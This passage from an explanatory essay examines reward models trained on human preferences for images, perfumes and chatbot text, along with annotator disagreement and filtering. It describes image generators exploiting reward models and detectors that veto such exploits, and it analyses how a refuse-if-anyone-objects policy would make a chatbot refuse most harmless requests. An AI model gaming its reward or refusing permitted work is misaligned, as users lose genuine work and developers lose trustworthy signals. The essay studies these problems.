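Here $v$ is 1 if a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. If a picture has garbled text, a preference score of 1.2 becomes 0, while a score of −0.5 stays the same. A picture without an exploit gets no bonus, because a bonus would let the generator raise its reward just by satisfying the detectors. When the researchers added the detectors' verdicts as a bonus, the win rate was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the veto.

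| Reward used in training | Win rate against the original generator |
|---|---|
| Human preference only | 50.7% |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% |
| The same, with a limit on unrequested content | 64.2% |
| The same, with a veto on exploits | 63.5% |
| Average of the last two generators' weights | 66.0% |

The veto changed which prompts the generator did badly on, but did not by itself improve the overall result. The version without the veto clearly lost to the original on 204 prompts and the version with it on 234, but only 92 of these prompts were the same. Averaging the two generators' weights combined some of their strengths.

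These win rates come from an AI judge, and each is the best of five checkpoints selected on the same 1,000 prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of five equally good checkpoints would add about 1.5 percentage points if their errors were independent, so selection can't account for the main gains. The main results ranked similarly on 791 other prompts, although the gains were smaller and the veto made no difference. The researchers trained each version only once.

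Human votes on Arena's leaderboard confirm that the full method helped. It raised the generator's Elo rating from 1,133 to 1,202, which implies that people would choose the final generator's picture over the original's about 60% of the time, or between 57% and 62% if the published margins are 95% intervals. The version without the veto or weight averaging reached 1,190. The remaining 12 points are well within the margin of error, so the votes don't show that penalising the observed exploits helped.

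Larger preference datasets improved the results. With the faithfulness score and the limit on unrequested content in place, the win rate was 53.7% with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000 and 64.2% with the full set. But 10,000 votes with both of these measures worked at least as well as 5 million without them. This is encouraging for a fragrance maker, who will never have 5 million votes but can check separately whether a blend matches the brief, contains an unwanted note or exploits a known flaw in the model.

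Training can more easily worsen a generator that is already good, such as Ideogram-4. Because training could badly damage its ability to render text, the researchers included a score for correct text in every run. With only that score and human preference as the reward, the trained version won 26.6% of its comparisons with the original. Adding the faithfulness score and the limit on unrequested content raised this to 55.3%.

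### How average taste narrows variety

Optimisation can also reduce variety when the reward model is accurate. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible generator produces each output $x$ with probability

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original generator and $r$ is the reward. Suppose the original produces equal numbers of warm and cool pictures, and people choose the warm ones 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1 in the Bradley-Terry model. With $\beta=1$, 73% of the new outputs will be warm, the same as the share of votes. With $\beta=0.5$, the figure is 88%, and with $\beta=0.1$, it is 99.995%. A majority preference has then become the only style on offer, although the reward model made no mistake.

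One reply is that users got what they wanted. They voted for these pictures without knowing which model had made them, and the human ratings of Ban and colleagues' final generator suggest that most would do so again. If someone asks for "cat in red moccasins" without specifying a style, it is reasonable to give them the most popular one.

This reply is weaker when the user specified a style, as in the storybook example. It also depends on the house style reflecting people's taste. HPSv2 and PickScore both learned from human choices but pull pictures in opposite directions, so at least part of the style comes from how researchers collected the votes or built the model. Votes between two pictures also can't show whether people would like to see the same style a hundred times, since they might choose a vivid sunset in each comparison but find a gallery of them dull.

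To measure this, a developer could ask people to choose between sets of ten outputs as well as between single ones. A fragrance maker could do the same with ranges of five perfumes. If people prefer the more varied range, but the perfumes the model scores highest win the individual comparisons, the company should add a reward for variety or stop optimising sooner. Personal models would preserve some variety between customers, but each customer might still be offered perfumes that are too similar.

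### When every test uses up a sample

An image generator can try a million pictures against its reward model, but someone has to mix and smell each perfume. Bayesian optimisation is designed for searches with few, expensive tests. It usually uses a Gaussian process, a model that predicts a mean $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $s(x)$ for each untested recipe from the results for similar ones. A common rule is to test the recipe with the highest value of

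$$\mu(x)+\kappa\,s(x)$$

where $\kappa$ sets how much the search favours uncertain recipes. Suppose recipe A has a predicted rating of 6.0 with an uncertainty of 0.2, and recipe B has 5.5 with an uncertainty of 1.0. With $\kappa=1$, A scores 6.2 and B scores 6.5, so the kitchen makes B next. If B is bad, the model learns that immediately and the loss is one batch.

Uncertainty counts in a recipe's favour here because people are about to taste it. If a company has to choose a product without another test, it should subtract the uncertainty instead. A would then score 5.8 and B 4.5.

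Solnik, Golovin and colleagues (2017) used this method at Google to improve chocolate chip cookies, and described the results in *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert*. The software proposed amounts of ingredients, chefs baked the cookies, and tasters rated them in a survey. The software then used the ratings to propose the next recipe. The chefs could change a proposal if they strongly believed it was necessary, but they had to record the change.

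After 144 experiments, the process had produced highly rated cookies with some unexpected recipes. The Californian version had much less sugar than expected, and the Pittsburgh version contained cayenne pepper. The kitchens and conditions also differed, so this doesn't show that people in Pittsburgh like spicier food. *Google Vizier*, a paper about the software, reports that dough made in large batches sat for longer, which made the cayenne taste much stronger. Similarly, a perfume may smell different after a month in the bottle.

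The highest rating in such a search is also probably partly luck. If 144 recipes were equally good and each average rating had a standard error of 0.3 points, the top-rated recipe would still score about 0.8 points above the average. A company should therefore remake the top few recipes and test them on new tasters before choosing a winner.

Preferential Bayesian optimisation asks people to choose between two blends instead of rating each one. González, Dai and colleagues (2017) introduced one version in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*. For every pair of blends, a Gaussian process estimates the probability that people will prefer one to the other, and how uncertain that estimate is. The algorithm then draws at random one set of preferences that fits the answers so far, and finds the blend that would win most often under it. It pairs this blend with the one for which the estimated probability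 is most uncertain. People choose between the two, and the process repeats with their answer included.

Early in the search, the random draws differ widely, so people compare many kinds of blend. Later, the draws become similar, and the search concentrates on a few blends. Ranking blends by how often they win is closely related to the Borda count, so this method also ignores how strongly people who preferred other blends dislike the winner.

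Neither method searches well when it has to adjust a hundred ingredients with a hundred tests. A perfumer could start from a good blend, let the software vary five or six ingredients, and use an existing reward model's predictions as the first guess. Each comparison would then correct the reward model's predictions for blends similar to those being tested.

### Designed molecules and Osmo's claims

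A search can also look for new fragrance molecules. The largest known effort is by Osmo, a company that grew out of the Google research behind the Principal Odor Map. Before Osmo launched, a reporter smelled several molecules whose odors a model had predicted before anyone had smelled them. *This Startup Is Using AI to Unearth New Smells* describes one as resembling saffron, with hints of leather and black tea. A few impressive samples show that the model can find interesting smells, but not how many of its predictions failed.

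Osmo says it has mapped 3 billion molecules and synthesised 8,000. The 8,000 are much more informative because people can smell them and check whether the model was right. A molecule with a pleasant predicted smell is useful only if it is also safe, affordable and stable, and works well with other ingredients.

In November 2026, Osmo's founder, Alex Wiltschko, said that its model had reached "human-level olfactory intelligence". Apart from MIT Technology Review's original article, the fullest account is an automatically written French summary, Le Fil IA's *Une start-up de l'olfaction affirme que son nez artificiel à base d'IA* (2026). According to Osmo, the model detects and distinguishes odors as well as an average person and creates scents about as well as a junior perfumer. The company says it has more than 10 million human labels and about 70 trained raters, and that in October it beat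 the in-house perfumers of one of the world's largest consumer-goods companies.

The system accepts requests in ordinary language. When asked for a scent based on a Portuguese egg tart for men aged 18 to 23, it produced three formulas with creamy, coconut and fruity profiles within minutes. A robot the size of a school bus mixes the samples. The fragrance industry already uses the technology, including in work for Procter & Gamble. Osmo told Cosmetics & Toiletries that it also planned a factory in New Jersey to combine robotics with fragrance development, and described AI as a new tool for perfumers.

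Ten million labels would be an unusually large dataset, but they could cover few smells or many. The panel that tested the Principal Odor Map produced at least 660,000 ratings for 400 molecules, or 1,650 each. At that rate, 10 million labels would cover about 6,000 samples. Osmo could instead have collected a few labels on each of many more samples, which would probably help a model more with new smells but provide less information about how much people disagree. Labels from trained raters are also better evidence of how something smells than of whether customers like it.

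The victory over the perfumers is the claim closest to what a reward model is for, but it is hard to assess because Le Fil IA's account does not say how many briefs there were, who judged the scents, or whether they judged blind. If there was only one brief, two equally good competitors would each have had a 50% chance of winning. Convincing evidence would include many briefs, customers who smelled both entries without knowing their origin, and the results of every contest, including losses. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports MIT Technology Review's observation that not everyone is convinced the technology can deliver.

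The smell scientist Avery Gilbert had already criticised Osmo's earlier publicity in *The Great and Powerful Os(mo)*. In January 2026, the company boasted that it had more "published" patents on fragrance chemicals for the previous year than all its competitors combined. Gilbert found five published applications and no granted patents. Four of the five relied on descriptions from a trained panel and a master perfumer, which resembles the slow, traditional process Osmo says it is replacing. The four later applications don't mention the AI model, although Gilbert accepts that it may have suggested the molecules.

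Gilbert also objects that Osmo claimed rights to 400 commercially available molecules that it had used to train its model. This is partly mistaken, because according to the patent filing that Gilbert quotes, the molecules were used for "evaluation and validation", which matches the test set of Lee and colleagues. But the main objection still holds, because the AI did not design molecules that were already for sale.

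Gilbert's strongest criticism concerns Osmo's claim of success rates ten times the industry norm. The patent applications list the molecules worth patenting but not the ones that smelled bad or had no smell, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. Gilbert wrote before the November announcements, and his criticism doesn't show that the announcements are false. Osmo could answer it by publishing its predictions for a batch of new molecules before synthesising them, then publishing the panel's ratings of the whole batch.

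### When to stop and ask people again

Developers can't use a rising reward to decide when to stop optimising, because the reward also rises during over-optimisation. The rule that Mao and colleagues used to trigger retraining is a better signal. A fragrance maker could have its model score twenty perfumes that people already love. Once the candidates found by optimising against the model score higher on average than those twenty, either the search has found something exceptional or the model is wrong. The company should have people smell the candidates before continuing.

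A second signal is growing disagreement among several versions of the reward model, which suggests the search has left the region the ratings cover. The versions can share an error, so the company also needs human checks at fixed intervals, even when all the scores look good.

Each check should compare the latest blend with both the original and the best earlier blend. If people prefer the round-three blend to the original 70% of the time, and the round-six blend to the original 60% of the time, both look like improvements, but the last three rounds may have made the perfume worse. The raters should be people whose judgments did not train the model, and the developer should add their answers to the training data only after recording the result.

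Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If nothing has changed and a developer runs five independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 23% chance that at least one will appear significant. Testing at the 1% level keeps the overall chance below 5%, but each test then needs more comparisons to detect a real change. With a small budget, two or three larger checks may be better than asking a few people after every round.

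The last check should resemble how people will use the product. Sweet or strong samples can do well in a quick comparison and become tiresome later. If all the data come from quick comparisons, the reward model and the search will not account for this. The company could give customers both the final blend and an earlier one to wear for two weeks each, in random order, and then let them choose a full bottle of either one to keep.

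## Whether the same lessons hold for language models

Companies that train chatbots also rely on the judgments of people who disagree. Pooling those judgments loses the same information for text as for perfume, because the mathematics doesn't depend on what people are judging. Other lessons depend on how people behave, so they need to be tested with people judging text.

### Whether annotators have preferences to report

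Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that before developers combine annotators' answers, they should ask whether those answers express preferences at all. They distinguish four kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | What produces it | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but has to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
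| Constructed preference | The person forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | The person misunderstands the task or doesn't read the text | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | Train on it, and represent disagreement |

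The idea of a non-attitude comes from opinion surveys. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions hardly correlated with their own answers months later.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problem in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot replies rated by people in many countries. They found 44 cases in which the same person gave the same reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator rated an ordinary reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 at different times. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference.

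These shares don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the sample left out everyone who repeated their score. The classification also depends on what the researchers thought people could plausibly care about. They counted all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but an annotator could have wavered between rating a greeting as polite and as useless.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of similar prompts. On three pairs they considered equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing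 automatic shutdown.

The average ratings of these two prompts also differed, at 79.6 and 64.7. The annotators as a group seem to have found the first more alarming, perhaps because it sounds more like sabotage. Adding raters would not remove an effect of wording that most people share.

### What filtering removes

To measure inconsistency across the whole of PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator and theme, they calculated

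$$\text{inconsistency ratio}=\frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the person's ratings}}$$

The random sets contain as many prompts as the theme does. A ratio well below 1 means the person gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. The researchers take a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by more than 13 points, but their detailed results imply smaller effects. The 13 points are the gap in mean ratings between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

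For the labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the result for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The headline figure is probably the sum of these, 28 prompts or 18.7%. Many of the votes were also close by design, because PluriHarms aimed to take 64% of its prompts from the middle of the harm scale.

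A more serious problem is that the ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat their answers. Suppose an annotator scores five self-harm prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because the prompts range from a request for prevention advice to a request for methods. The variance is 800. If random sets of this annotator's ratings also have an average variance of 800, the ratio is 1, even if the annotator would give the same scores next week. Someone who gives all five prompts 90 without reading past the topic has a ratio of 0.

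Annotators with low ratios gave higher harm ratings (the correlation was −0.65), possibly because they object to whole topics while others judge each request. If so, filtering would remove the people who make finer distinctions, and a chatbot trained on the remaining ratings would probably refuse more requests.

Some evidence suggests that individual differences in these data are more than noise. In *PluriHarms*, the paper that introduced the dataset, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 a person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict the same person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was 19.5 points, compared with 25.6 when it received the group's mean ratings instead. Part of the gain may come from learning that someone gives high numbers to everything. The comparison also doesn't show whether people with high inconsistency ratios are predictable, but anyone with the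 data could check this by calculating the error separately for each half of the annotators.

A retest would be a more direct way to find out whether a filter removes noise or people with a different view. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, in a different session if possible. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget, which seems a small price for that information.

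### Readers who disagree about stories

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found agreement close to chance among seven students of English or psychology who compared 60 pairs of short stories. Each pair had one story by a reasoning model (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and one by a counterpart without reasoning training (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3). The students chose the better story overall and on authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity.

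Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.070 across the six judgments, and two students made the same overall choice of story only 51.9% of the time. The researchers argue that the students valued different qualities. For each student, the researchers fitted a separate model that predicted the overall choice from the other five judgments. Some students' overall choices depended more on engagement and authenticity, while others' reflected many qualities. For six of the seven students, the kappa between the overall choice and the quality that best matched it was 0.47 to 0.83, which the researchers say random answers would not produce.

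A random first impression could make a student's answers about a pair of stories agree with each other, though independent random answers wouldn't. Suppose a student picks a story on a whim, then picks the same one for engagement 85% of the time. Kappa would be 0.70, but a week later the student might choose the other story for both. The students made all six judgments of a pair together and never judged a pair twice, so we can't tell from this part of the data whether they had a stable way of weighing qualities or their choices were noise.

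Differences in how the students weighted the same qualities also can't explain most of the disagreement, because they barely agreed on which story was more complex or more authentic. Alpha was 0.018 for narrative complexity and 0.037 for authenticity, no higher than the 0.038 for overall preference. It was higher for empathy, at 0.186.

The better evidence for lasting taste is how often each student chose the reasoning model's story. The average was 55.2% of pairs, but one student chose it in 80% and another in 36.7%. If every student had a 55.2% chance of choosing it each time, fewer than one in 10,000 would reach 80%. That student evidently liked something that recurs in the reasoning models' stories. It may have been their style, since readers tended to prefer stories with shorter sentences.

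The amount of noise is still unknown. The students also had no tie option, so some choices may reflect no preference, as the researchers acknowledge. They could test their explanation without new data by estimating each student's weights from 30 pairs, then checking whether those weights predict the student's other 30 choices better than another student's weights do. Success would show that the weights are stable, but not that the student would judge each story's qualities the same way again.

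As with smells, people agree more when the items differ more. An earlier study used the same five qualities to rate stories by human writers and older models, many of them weak, and the average of several readers' ratings had a reliability of 0.60. In the new study, the average of five readers' ratings had a reliability of only about 0.27. By the usual formula, a developer would need more than 50 readers per pair to reach 0.8.

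*Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (Gan, Mooney and colleagues, 2025) found moderate agreement among four experts comparing data reports chosen from the full range of an AI judge's scores. Kendall's W was 0.51 to 0.65, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.35 to 0.53 between pairs of experts. This result is in the same direction as the story study's, but the material and raters differ too much between the two studies to isolate the effect of the score range.

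The story researchers also built an AI judge from several language models and checked it against ratings from the earlier study, where its scores had a correlation of 0.644 with people's. On the new pairs, it picked the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60. A developer who relied on the earlier check could have trained a writing model towards a style that readers only slightly preferred, or in DeepSeek's case did not prefer. The lesson that a reward model should be tested on the kind of items it will have to rank therefore holds for text too.

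### What people disagree about in chatbot answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged the same pair of chatbot answers. People's preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where they had only slight preferences. The researchers read samples of these pairs and identified ten causes of disagreement, in four classes: unclear requests, style, refusals and errors. A pair could have more than one cause. Leaving out refusals, the shares were:

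| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One user told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server, and the other imitated its command line. Like the raters of the sad piano piece, two raters who disagree about these answers may have the same taste but different ideas of what the user meant.

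Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than simple noise. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred the causes by reading the answers. Two answers can differ in length without length being why raters disagreed, and a rater might prefer the long answer one day and the short one another. Asking the same raters to compare the same answers again would show which causes produce lasting disagreement. If length is one of them, the developer can let users choose how long answers should be.

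Scores from ordinary reward models did not show where people disagreed. A Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels predicted people's choices with 66.3% accuracy, but its score differences distinguished a divisive pair from one on which people agreed only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A model that also predicted the spread of opinion had almost the same accuracy on choices (66.4%) and identified the divisive pair 61.5% of the time.

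The simpler version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which learns only from which answer won, reached 54.9% at identifying divisive pairs, and its accuracy on choices fell to 53.3%. The newer model also used ties and whether a preference was slight or strong. This supports collecting ties and preference strength for text, as for perfume, although the newer model's 61.5% is too low to rely on for any single pair.

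### Predicting taste in writing

Reward models can do well on ordinary chatbot data by detecting mistakes. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by discarding answers with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the request. Trained annotators then scored the remaining answers for creative quality, which produced 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese, in genres from advertisements to poetry.

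Four reward models that output a single score averaged 52.7%, where guessing would give 50%, and fourteen language models used as judges averaged 53.9%. One reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing scored 81.8% in English, and the researchers suggest that judging taste may require such reasoning. But the other two models of this kind scored 56.8% and 62.5%, and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model used as a judge, scored 48.1%. Reasoning alone therefore can't explain the best model's success.

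The benchmark includes a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better answer and the scores differed by at least one point. This is a weak filter, since any three people who must pick one of two answers will produce a majority. However, label noise alone can't explain the low scores, because one model learned a pattern that predicts the labels. That pattern may not be literary quality. The lengths of the preferred English answers varied three times as much as those of the rejected ones, so it would be useful to know how well length, or which model wrote the answer, predicts the winner.

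The averages also probably contain a mistake. Two reward models have identical English scores in all eight genres, so one row may be a copy of the other. This affects one of the eight figures behind the 52.7%, and correcting it is unlikely to change the conclusion.

Training on stories seems to help models judge them. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 1,133 story prompts in which a model must pick the best of four stories, so guessing would score 25%. The best existing model, GPT-4o, scored 66.3%. Qwen3-8B scored 53.5% as a judge, while a reward model built on it and trained with about 100,000 pairs of stories scored 75.0%.

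Some of the training pairs ranked two stories by their number of readers, and others paired a human-written story with a version that a language model had deliberately made worse. Most of the test labels began as votes by four language models, which people then checked. People may accept a proposed answer that they would not have chosen themselves. The 75.0% is therefore good evidence that data about stories improve predictions of these labels, but weaker evidence that the model predicts what readers enjoy.

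### Reasons and facts

Asking for reasons is more useful for text than for smells, because developers can check some of the reasons. If an annotator rejects an answer for giving the wrong date, the developer can look up the date. Reasons can also reveal that two answers respond to different questions. Chua and colleagues, who collected a written reason for every rating, give the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A vote would pick one date, but the reasons would show that a good answer should mention both.

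The warning from the jam experiments applies less to factual answers, because explaining a choice may lead someone to notice an error. It probably still applies to fiction, where a reader who prefers a story may name its vivid opening because that is easy to describe. Stated reasons for moral judgments should also be treated with caution, since choice blindness occurs in moral decisions.

The noise ceiling also means something different when answers can be factually wrong. A model of perfume preferences can do no better than predict what people like. But if most annotators miss an error in a chatbot's answer, a reward model that detects it will judge the answer more accurately while predicting their choices less well. Developers should therefore check facts separately and use human votes for matters such as tone, length and style.

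### Rereading a text and tracing a cause

Text is easier to copy exactly than a smell, but harder to judge afresh. A rater may not recognise a coded vial from last week, but a reader is more likely to remember how a story ends and which one they chose, so the repeat rule is less reliable for memorable texts than for smells. Developers can wait longer between readings, or repeat the same kind of contrast with new texts, as the 60 pairs of stories happened to do. New texts can show whether someone still prefers short sentences, for example, but not whether they would judge a particular story the same way twice.

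Smell researchers can sometimes confirm that a disagreement is lasting by tracing it to a receptor gene, as they did for androstenone, but research on text has no equivalent. Li, Mire and colleagues found that annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included. People who had experienced more online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, but this correlation doesn't show that the experience was the cause.

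The evidence here is better for smell, but the androstenone gene also explained only a small share of the variance. With text, as with smell, a developer will usually learn more about individuals from their own repeated judgments than from their background.

### When people can't each have their own answer

If half of customers like a bold perfume and half like a mild one, a company can sell both. Letting each user choose also works for many disagreements about text, including length, format and style. It doesn't work when an answer affects people other than the user. For example, if one user's settings allow instructions for sabotaging a reactor, people living near the reactor can't protect themselves by choosing stricter settings.

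Political questions can have the same structure. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 49% of young Malaysians supported continued privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% favoured equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia favoured equal treatment. A chatbot can explain both positions, but a country has to adopt one policy. Settling which policy is fair takes a procedure people can accept, such as a vote with protections for minorities, and more accurate estimates of these percentages would not be enough.

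A company that sets rules for a chatbot also needs a procedure for handling disagreement among raters, and the choice of procedure can matter more than the reward model. Zhang and colleagues mention a policy of refusing a request if anyone thinks complying is unsafe. Suppose each rater mistakenly objects to a harmless request 2% of the time. With five independent raters, the chatbot would refuse about 10% of harmless requests. With 100, it would refuse about 87%. Mistakes that mostly cancel out in an average can decide the result when one objection is enough, so raters should confirm their objections before the company acts on them.

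Excluding people also matters more for a chatbot company than for a perfumer. A perfumer can reasonably drop tasters who contradict themselves, because those tasters don't have to buy the perfume. If a chatbot company drops inconsistent annotators from the panel that sets its rules, they lose their say in rules that will still apply to them. The company could instead keep everyone on the panel, let them answer that they have no view, and discard particular answers, such as ratings of greetings.
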